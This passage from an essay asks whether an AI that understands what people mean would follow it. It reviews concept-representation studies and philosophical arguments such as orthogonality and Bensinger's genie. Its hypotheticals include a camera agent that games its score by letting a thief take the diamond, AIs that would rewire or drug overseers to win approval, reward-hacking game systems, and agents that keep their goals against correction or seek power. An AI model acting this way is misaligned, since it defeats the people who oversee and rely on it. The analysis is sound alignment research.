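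*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found that models largely agree with people about which items belong in a category, but agree much less about how items differ within one. The study used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The researchers extracted each item's representation from more than 40 models, sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the clusters with those categories. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had one of the highest scores, 0.60, and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

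People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category, such as "bird", then compared the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlations were below 0.2 for most models, and BERT's was 0.38.

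This could mean the models have a different concept of a bird, one that covers roughly the same members but doesn't clearly distinguish typical birds from unusual ones. However, the test relies on one simple measure of similarity between representations. A model could encode in some other way that penguins are unusual birds, and Shani and colleagues didn't intervene on the models to find out which similarities they use.

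They also conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Their score adds the information that a grouping preserves about individual items to the spread of items within each group, and lower is better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the comparison seems biased towards the models, because the method that produced their clusters minimises this spread. Categories that people settled on for other reasons were likely to look less efficient.

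Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't test closed models like GPT-5 and Claude. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters. But architecture mattered more than size in their results, so larger models may not have closed the gap.

### Words that a model is ready to use

More direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a model's internal activity disposes it to produce, whether or not it produces them.

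To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the list of activations at the chosen layer for the token at position t, and h_final(t′) is the list at the final layer for the same or a later token. Multiplying h(t) by J and passing the result through the model's output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because a pattern of activations could lead to a word in one context by accident. A word scores highly on the lens when the pattern tends to lead to it across many contexts.

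The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As the model counted to five, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words about introspection such as "thoughts". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its raw sequence.

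These representations also do well on the intervention test. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the representations the training had implanted undid most of the improvement.

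There is some evidence of consistency too. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary posted on social media, gives the example of "France". Once the representation of France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A model with a separate rule for each question wouldn't need a shared representation.

The findings are evidence against the claim that nothing inside a language model corresponds to human concepts, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it also has many alien concepts. The lens describes activity only in words from the model's vocabulary, so it can't identify a concept that people have no word for. In its basic form it also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. The lens doesn't pick out most of the model's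 internal features.

A list of active concepts also doesn't show what a system is thinking. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence wouldn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

The results come from Anthropic's researchers studying the company's own model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is far from an independent test of all the claims.

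### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues tested consistency by comparing models' explanations of a concept with their use of it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme makes alternate lines rhyme, fails to complete a poem in that scheme, and then identifies that its own words don't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages.

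"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models got about 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong. They got about 27% of the classifications wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper reports this classification failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate for random guessing.

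Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had a stable but mistaken concept or an unstable one. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed the model its own answer in a separate conversation and asked whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, which suggests that their concepts were unstable.

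DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time. But it still misclassified almost a quarter of the examples in the main test and got about half of the editing tasks wrong. This pattern would fit a stable concept that differs from the textbook one, though the examples it produced for itself may also have been easier.

It isn't clear how well people would have done, because Mancoridis and colleagues don't report scores for a human comparison group. They do give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some tasks also leave room for disagreement. For example, to test the psychological concepts, experts had to judge which biases were present in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

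An automated version of the test used questions that the models wrote and graded themselves. One question described two people at a family reunion, where one person's father and the other person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people would be third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading it. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose count of the generations. Such an error is evidence that the model reasons unreliably with the concept, but only weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

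All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The argument about exams doesn't depend on these rates, and it applies to a new model until somebody has checked that the model can use the concepts it defines.

### Accurate predictions without the concept

A system that uses many narrow rules in place of a concept should fail when a new task requires that concept. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The network's predictions of where the planets would go next explained more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

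The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include r.

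The test may have been harsher than it looks, because the network may have had almost no way to learn the planets' masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does. A planet does tug its sun slightly, but the researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance, and even Jupiter moves our Sun by only about a third of that. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly. The missing masses can't explain all of the network's failure, though, because the way the force weakens with distance along a single orbit doesn't depend on knowing the mass.

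This network seems to lack the concept of force. That isn't very surprising, since Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without it. The theorems about capable agents don't apply to the network, because it learned only one task. The result is also weak evidence about large language models, which are trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law, though they might not apply it to a list of coordinates.

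Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello are more revealing because they suggest what a network might have instead of the human concept. The team trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, after which each network's preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time or more. They then gave each network small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position on the board. They checked whether the network gave the same answer for two games that had reached the same position and tended to give different answers for different positions, as a network that models the board should.

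| Network | Same position, same answer: without game training | With game training | Different positions told apart: without game training | With game training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A score of 1 is perfect. Training on 20 million games did not help the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, treat the same position consistently. In every kind of network, including the two not in the table, training on games made different positions harder to tell apart.

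The networks seem to have learned to treat some different Othello positions alike. Two positions can allow the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict moves can often ignore the difference between them. Vafa and colleagues found that all their networks were more likely to treat positions alike if the legal moves were the same. When they trained networks to draw the full board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied the right legal moves.

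This need not conflict with the earlier experiment, in which changing an Othello network's internal representation of a tile changed its moves. That experiment is good evidence that the network uses some of the board, but a network could produce the same result while keeping poor track of tiles that don't affect the next move. Its concept of a position would then be coarser than a player's.

The predictor in the diamond vault example could have a similarly coarse concept. If two arrangements of the vault always produce the same footage, training on footage doesn't reward the predictor for distinguishing them, even if only one contains the diamond.

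## The view that understanding what people mean brings compliance

A request always leaves out countless exceptions, as Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) explains, and a competent person fills them in from context or asks. If a vault's owner tells a guard to let nobody in, the guard will still open the door to the fire brigade when he smells smoke, and most people would think him stupid if he didn't. An AI much more intelligent than the guard should understand the order at least as well as he does. Some writers conclude that it would also follow the order as the owner meant it. If they are right, there is little reason to fear that a highly intelligent AI would cause a disaster by carrying out a badly worded instruction.

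### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks several stories of this kind. In one, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

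Loosemore thinks these stories depend on a hidden assumption, which he calls the doctrine of logical infallibility. An AI that follows the doctrine can be uncertain about the world and attach a probability to each of its conclusions. But once it reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever the evidence. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan must result from a design error, it answers that it doesn't care.

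He argues that no very intelligent system could work like this. It would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its information goes out of date, and that it sometimes has to stop a calculation at a point that affects the answer. It would therefore know it was fallible but have to act as if it weren't. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the paper, Loosemore adds that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake today has probably done the same many times before, and could hardly have become superintelligent that way.

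Loosemore blames the doctrine on the idea of AI as a logic engine driven entirely by explicit goal statements. He prefers a design in which a huge number of weak constraints jointly determine the system's behaviour, so that no single badly worded goal can control it. He says that human minds work this way, so the design has about seven billion successful examples, while the logic engine has none. He predicts that a logic engine would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself to use weak constraints.

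The argument treats two kinds of mistake as one. Suppose the AI's objective is to raise the level of dopamine in human brains. If it gets the dose wrong, it has made a mistake by its own standards and has good reason to correct it. But if the programmers wanted people to be happy in the ordinary sense and wrote "dopamine" because they thought it came to the same thing, the mistake was theirs. Their protest is excellent evidence of what they wanted, and the AI may believe it, but it is no evidence that the drip will fail to raise dopamine. One of the first readers to comment on Loosemore's essay made this point by calling the programmed goal "B001". An AI built to maximise B001 could realise that its makers had meant something else and still have no reason to stop maximising it.

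So an AI that answers "I don't care" needn't think itself infallible, and could be humble about every belief it has. The argument from the AI's past fails for the same reason. An AI with the dopamine objective doesn't have to ignore any evidence about how the world works. It can predict the programmers' horror accurately and take it into account when it plans. An agent that can rebuild itself usually has a reason to keep its current goal. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, compares such an agent to a footballer who wants his team to win. Changing that goal might lead him to join the other side, which would hurt the team he now wants to win.

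Loosemore is right to criticize how his opponents sometimes put their case. One passage he quotes, from a MIRI FAQ by Luke Muehlhauser, begins with a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" and ends with people sitting in jars. If the machine aimed at benevolence in the ordinary sense, the jars would be a mistake by its own standards, and people's protests would be good evidence of that. The story only makes sense if the designers failed to give the machine that objective. How likely they are to fail depends on their skill and can't be inferred from the machine's intelligence.

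### Checking with the programmers

Loosemore also proposes that designers include "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that had to consult the programmers before acting should have consulted them about the rewiring.

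Each of them is right about a different check. If the AI may do nothing without prior approval, then rewiring a brain needs approval too, and Loosemore's question has no good answer. If approval is instead a quantity for the AI to maximise, the AI can get more of it by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore's version is the better design, though it isn't foolproof. The AI could win approval for a plan by describing it misleadingly, and to prevent that, the rule would also have to require approval for the description.

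Either way, the check works because somebody put the programmers' intentions into the system that selects the AI's actions. A very intelligent AI without the check would understand those intentions just as well.

### Weighing one goal against another

In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), a Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a conclusion like Loosemore's without relying on any theory of AI design. He criticizes the story of an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He considers such stories self-refuting because the AI in them is brilliant yet makes elementary blunders of misunderstanding. He argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to add, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker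 intends. He says a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head only in a television comedy.

An AI can have both abilities and still flood the town. Suppose the dam's AI aims to keep the water level steady, limit wear on the turbines and earn money from electricity. It balances these three goals better than any engineer could, even as the weather and the price of power change, and it knows the engineers wouldn't want a flood. But protecting the townspeople's lives isn't one of its goals, so however good it gets at balancing the three, a flood counts against a plan only if it would affect the water level, the turbines or the income.

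Pinker might reply that such a system doesn't deserve to be called intelligent. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a machine that pursues one goal and is oblivious to all others "artificially stupid". Loosemore answered the complaint that he was only redefining "superintelligence" to exclude the cases he disliked by saying that there are substantive grounds for putting the two kinds of system in different categories. He may be right, but the town's residents need to know what the machine can do to them, and that doesn't depend on how it is classified.

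The best reply to Pinker is an argument he makes a few paragraphs earlier. He says a superintelligent AI needn't want to dominate anyone, because goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is a good argument, but it also implies that intelligence doesn't bring concern for the townspeople.

He makes a stronger point when he asks why engineers skilled enough to build such a machine would put it in charge without testing it. Testing would catch many bad objectives, including the dam's if the tests covered floods. Yudkowsky's smiley AI would be harder to catch because it works well throughout its development. While its powers are ordinary, making real people smile may be the best it can do. It switches to making smileys after it gains abilities it never had during the tests.

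In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more cautious argument. She accepts that machines often misinterpret instructions. One programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards. But she doubts that a machine could surpass people at every mental task while still lacking common sense and needing someone to give it a goal. She argues that human intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals, values, a sense of self and a social environment. She thinks the goals of a generally intelligent AI would probably have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing.

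If Mitchell is right, designers couldn't simply give a superintelligence a goal, whether that goal was making paperclips or something harmless. If they instead had to bring it up as parents bring up a child, it might not acquire the values they hoped for.

Some evidence from machines also counts against Mitchell's view. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung observes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results, can produce systems that excel at collecting more or less any reward. Some game-playing systems learned to score by moving in circles indefinitely, without playing the game as its designers intended. Systems like these are usually neural networks, which have more in common with Loosemore's preferred design than with a logic engine, so avoiding logic engines isn't enough to avoid the problem. But they are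 also narrow, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward. Mitchell's view may therefore still be true of more general systems. Even then, it would only narrow the range of possible goals, and someone would have to show that the remaining goals include doing what people mean.

### Moral reasons that move whoever grasps them

Some philosophers hold that certain kinds of knowledge motivate anyone who has them. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) presents this as a dispute between followers of David Hume and followers of Immanuel Kant. Humeans think people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. Someone who wants gin will put down her glass if she learns it contains petrol, but she will still want gin. According to the essay, Kantians believe that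 some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

A related view in moral philosophy is motivational internalism. In the strong form that Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. Dung credits Olle Häggström with an argument that applies this to AI:

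1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

The premises are fairly popular among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% favoured internalism, and 45% opposed it. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer specialists are likely to accept both premises than if the two views were unrelated. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, which applies to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither.

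Dung's main reply works even if strong internalism is true. Philosophers have long argued about amoralists, people who can teach ethics and give excellent moral advice but feel no motivation to act on it. Strong internalists don't deny that such people could exist, but they say that an amoralist who announces that killing is wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because she isn't motivated to act on it. Internalism is thus a condition on what counts as a moral judgement, and we can't use it to predict what an AI will do once it knows enough ethics. If a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

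An AI could predict people's moral judgements, even about cases nobody has considered, without making any of its own, just as a historian can predict what a phlogiston theorist would say without believing in phlogiston.

Yudkowsky once listed the falsity of moral internalism as part of the view that intelligence can serve any goal, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes. If Dung is right, that view doesn't require internalism to be false. Bostrom (2012) reaches the same conclusion in another way in *The Superintelligent Will*. He grants for the sake of argument that moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, but argues that an AI could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires.

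The philosopher Peter Railton has an empirical argument that is harder to dismiss. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to the evidence in it may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, an AI that became generally intelligent might also tend to become responsive to moral considerations, though Railton doesn't claim that it must. But psychopaths have human brains, and abilities that depend on each other in human brains might not do so in a machine with a different design and training.

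A moral AI might also disobey its owner. If the owner had stolen the diamond, an AI that cared about doing right might return it to the person she took it from. The Oxford University Press essay raises the worse possibility that superintelligent beings converge on values that give no importance to humans. An AI designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside for what it considered a higher purpose.

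### When the makers' intent is part of the task

Loosemore's prediction holds for one kind of AI. Suppose the vault AI's objective is to do what the owner wants, but it is uncertain what that is and treats her words as evidence. It is considering sealing the diamond in concrete. It assigns an 80% probability to her wanting this, and it scores the plan at +1 if she does and −2 if she doesn't. The expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it starts mixing the concrete.

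The owner sees the mixer and shouts at it to stop. The AI estimates that she would do this 5% of the time if she wanted the concrete and 90% of the time if she didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she wants it is now

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

The expected score falls to about −1.5, so the AI stops. It has treated the conflict with her intentions as a sign of error, as Loosemore said a clever machine would.

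This AI also has no reason to drug the owner so that she agrees to everything. A drugged owner would say "yes" whether or not she wanted the concrete, so her answer provides no evidence and the figure stays at 18%. An AI whose objective was to hear her say "yes" would drug her. The designers still have to be careful about which wants the objective covers, because if it includes any the owner might come to have, the AI could satisfy it by giving her new wants that are easier to fulfil.

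Engineers have built simple systems that learn goals from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Mitchell describes in her column, a machine infers what people want from what they do, instead of receiving a fixed objective. In related work, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which looked best. Mitchell doubts that such methods will extend easily to kindness or truthfulness, which depend much more on context.

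An AI of this kind does comply better when it understands people better. The 5% and the 90% come from its model of the owner. If it wrongly believed that she shouts at every machine regardless of what she wants, it would keep pouring.

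## The view that understanding and goals are separate

An AI that aims to do what the vault's owner wants will serve her better as it learns more about her, but somebody has to give it that aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that understanding people doesn't guarantee that an AI will have this aim, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Soares writes that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that the program may not match its makers' intentions well.

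### From Hume to orthogonality

On Hume's view, beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of believing that an antibiotic cures a certain infection. A healthy pharmacist can believe this for years and never take the antibiotic.

"The owner would hate this plan" looks like a belief of the same kind. An AI could be certain of it and still carry out the plan, unless something else in the AI gave weight to the owner's feelings.

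Various rationalists disagree, according to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*. They think a woman who comes to believe she is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam might want to give it for that reason, even if she had no earlier desire to do her duty.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, and that this is true at more or less every level of intelligence. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake. According to the thesis, an extremely intelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

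The thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent with strong enough standing desires could still pursue any course of action. For example, the woman who now wants to give $200 to Oxfam may want a new coat more. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of goals and intelligence are impossible. But a highly intelligent agent might fail to grasp these truths, as Bostrom argues, or might have other desires that outweigh the motivation they provide.

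The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. A goal may have to be connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense some philosophers use. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. For example, he might schedule all his dental surgery for Tuesdays to avoid pain on the days he cares about.

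The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that the thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but not that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. The thesis could therefore be true even if every AI that anyone actually builds turns out to be kind.

So the thesis doesn't show by itself that AI is dangerous. MIRI combines it with a second thesis of Bostrom's, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. MIRI infers that an AI which doesn't ultimately care about human welfare would very likely want to disempower people. But this leaves open how likely engineers are to produce an AI that doesn't care.

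### Two agents with one world model

In a thought experiment, two AIs run copies of the same world model and differ only in how they choose plans. For any plan p, the model predicts two scores out of 100. V(p) is the score the vault's owner would give the plan if she knew everything about it and its results. C(p) is the score a piece of software would give the camera's footage for showing a clear, bright diamond. The verdict agent carries out the plan with the highest V, and the camera agent carries out the plan with the highest C.

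They have two plans to choose from:

| Plan | Owner's verdict, V | Camera score, C |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the diamond behind a steel bar that blocks part of the view | 90 | 60 |
| Let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph in front of the lens | 2 | 99 |

Suppose both agents answer questions honestly. If the engineers ask what the owner would think of the photograph, both say she would be appalled and would give the plan 2 out of 100. Both know the diamond would end up in the thief's bag. Both can explain what the owner means by "safe" and predict her verdict on a million other plans equally well. But the verdict agent fits the steel bar, while the camera agent opens the door to the thief.

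Their answers differ only when a question is about the agent itself, such as "Which plan will you choose?" This isn't a difference in understanding, because "you" refers to a different agent in each case. If the engineers ask what the camera agent will choose, both agents answer "the photograph."

A better world model can even make matters worse. Suppose an earlier version of the model wrongly predicted that the photograph would slip off the lens, and so gave that plan a camera score of 40. The camera agent would then have fitted the steel bar, as the owner wished. Once the model learns that the tape will hold, the agent chooses the photograph instead and lets the thief in.

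The example refutes the claim that any possible AI that understands what its owner wants must act on that understanding. One consistent counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible AI. An AI may be able to predict its owner's verdict without using that prediction to choose what to do.

But the example provides no evidence about how likely a camera agent is. The same method could produce an agent that ranks plans alphabetically, which nobody will build. The likelihood depends on how engineers build AI systems and what their techniques tend to produce.

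The example also assumes that the world model and the ranking of plans are separate parts, which may not be true in a neural network. If training shapes a network's knowledge and its choices together, learning what the owner wants might usually change what the network does, even though the example shows that such learning doesn't always change behavior.

### Bensinger's genie

Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) argues that a superintelligence could understand a wish perfectly well and still have a different objective. The essay replies to Richard Loosemore's claim that a dangerously powerful AI would be too clever to misread its instructions. In it, a man summons a superintelligence and wishes for his values to be fulfilled, with horrible results. He reasons that this can't have happened, because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or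 too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that its objective was different from his wish.

Much of the argument depends on the order of events. Programmers have to give the first version of the AI, which Bensinger calls the seed, an objective when neither they nor the seed fully understands human values. The seed then improves itself until it understands those values better than its makers do, but it judges every possible change to itself by the objective it already has.

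Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid the problem by telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to know what they are, because they have to write this instruction in terms the seed can already apply. Suppose they want it to adopt whatever values people would endorse after long reflection, and their code defines these as the answers people give to a questionnaire after a year's thought. The mature AI will know that the questionnaire was only a stand-in, but it will still adopt whatever values the answers express. If it already wants something else, it may make sure people give answers that suit it.

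In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. Bostrom notes that an agent might still change its final goals if others could inspect them and would only make deals with agents they trusted. It might also change them if it already had the final goal of becoming, say, more compassionate, but then its designers would have had to give it some concern for compassion at the start.

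The AI in Bensinger's essay follows its objective exactly, though the essay's title can be misread to mean that the AI understands its objective and disobeys it. The camera agent also follows its objective exactly. When the owner tells it to keep her diamond safe, it understands what she means but disobeys her, because her order has no effect on how it ranks plans.

Readers have also misunderstood Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding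 human values. The device doesn't understand anything, and he says his point was how much information it takes to specify what people value, which matters for what an AI has to want.

Even if understanding and goals are separate, engineers wouldn't necessarily have to write out every human value. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers should in principle be able to build an AI that understands "do what we mean" and is motivated to do it. They think this is unrealistic with current methods, because engineers train today's systems without understanding what goes on inside them.

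Those methods also limit what Bensinger's essay can show about present systems. He was writing about a seed AI whose programmers write its objective in code, but nobody writes a language model's objective that way. His argument about timing still applies if training fixes a system's aims before the system understands people, but it is weaker if the understanding comes first. Researchers disagree about how much language models have changed the problem. The essay gives good reason to think that an AI that understands what people want might not care about it, but showing that it doesn't care requires further evidence.

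### The comparison with contraception

People are a real example of understanding without compliance. Natural selection favoured ancestors with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who passed on more copies of their genes, either through their own children or by helping relatives. It left people with a desire for sex, which tended to lead to children in the ancestral environment. A biologist who takes a contraceptive pill can understand why that desire evolved without sharing the "goal" it evolved to serve.

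Yudkowsky has used this comparison for many years. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he observes that people can enjoy sex even when it can't lead to reproduction. In "AGI Ruin", his essay on MIRI's website, he treats human evolution as the only known case in which an optimisation process produced a general intelligence. Evolution selected very strictly for genetic fitness, but the intelligence it produced doesn't pursue genetic fitness.

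The gap was hard to see for most of human history, because people who pursued sex also had children. Contraception let people have sex without having children. The camera agent is similar. On ordinary nights, the diamond is safe whenever the picture of it is good, but once the agent discovers photographs, it can get a good picture without keeping the diamond safe.

One objection is that plenty of people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that very few people try to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and most tyrants never used their power to father thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child would keep the same personality and become immune to every illness. They expect that many parents would be thrilled with it, even though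 their genes would no longer be passed on.

This is good evidence that people don't care much about genes as such. It is less clear that human goals have been bad for human genes. There are more than eight billion people now, compared with perhaps a few million before farming, so human intelligence has so far served natural selection's "goal" rather well, measured by copies made. Birth rates are now falling, but the most striking part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on a technology that doesn't exist.

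Joe Carlsmith raises a more serious problem in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He points out that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want inclusive genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Biologists only worked it out in the twentieth century. Today's AI systems, by contrast, learn very early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that understanding them early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

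The biologist acquired her desires long before she understood evolution. Her case is good evidence that understanding doesn't automatically replace existing motives, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that understands people before its aims are settled. Natural selection also couldn't look ahead, whereas engineers who suspect that an AI has learned the wrong goal can test it in a situation where that goal and the intended one would lead to different behavior, and retrain it if it fails.

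### Whether anything corrects a wrong objective

Yudkowsky also argues more generally in "AGI Ruin" that an AI's understanding should improve more reliably than its objective, because reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at objectives that merely fit the training cases.

Suppose a lever in the vault jams on 30% of nights, and an AI in training puts the chance at 10%. On each night the AI incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Its average penalty is

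−0.3 ln 0.1 − 0.7 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.76,

compared with 0.61 if it had put the chance at 30%. Training will therefore tend to move its estimate towards the truth.

Suppose the verdict agent and the camera agent both train on 1,000 ordinary nights, and on each night the plan with the best picture is also the one the owner likes best. The agents choose the same plans and receive the same marks, so the marks don't lead training to favour either agent.

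Yudkowsky adds that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, but no limit to the number of objectives an agent could consistently hold. Good reasoning is also useful almost everywhere. An AI that learns to weigh evidence about levers will probably get better at predicting floods and thieves too, but this doesn't make it care more about the diamond. He and Soares conclude that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its good behaviour will. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls this one of the most central technical challenges. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* makes clear that the main obstacle isn't an AI confused about what its supervisors want.

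But besides training an AI on ordinary nights, engineers can stage a night with a photograph and give that plan a score of zero. The camera agent then scores lower than the verdict agent, and training corrects the objective much as it corrected the estimate about the lever. The engineers can also give more detailed feedback as the AI improves. For example, if it has learned never to open the vault to strangers, they can mark it down for keeping out the fire brigade.

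So a wrong objective can be corrected, and not every false belief is. The Othello networks described earlier kept treating some different positions alike, because the difference rarely affected which moves were legal. False beliefs may still be corrected much more reliably than wrong objectives, but the difference is one of degree.

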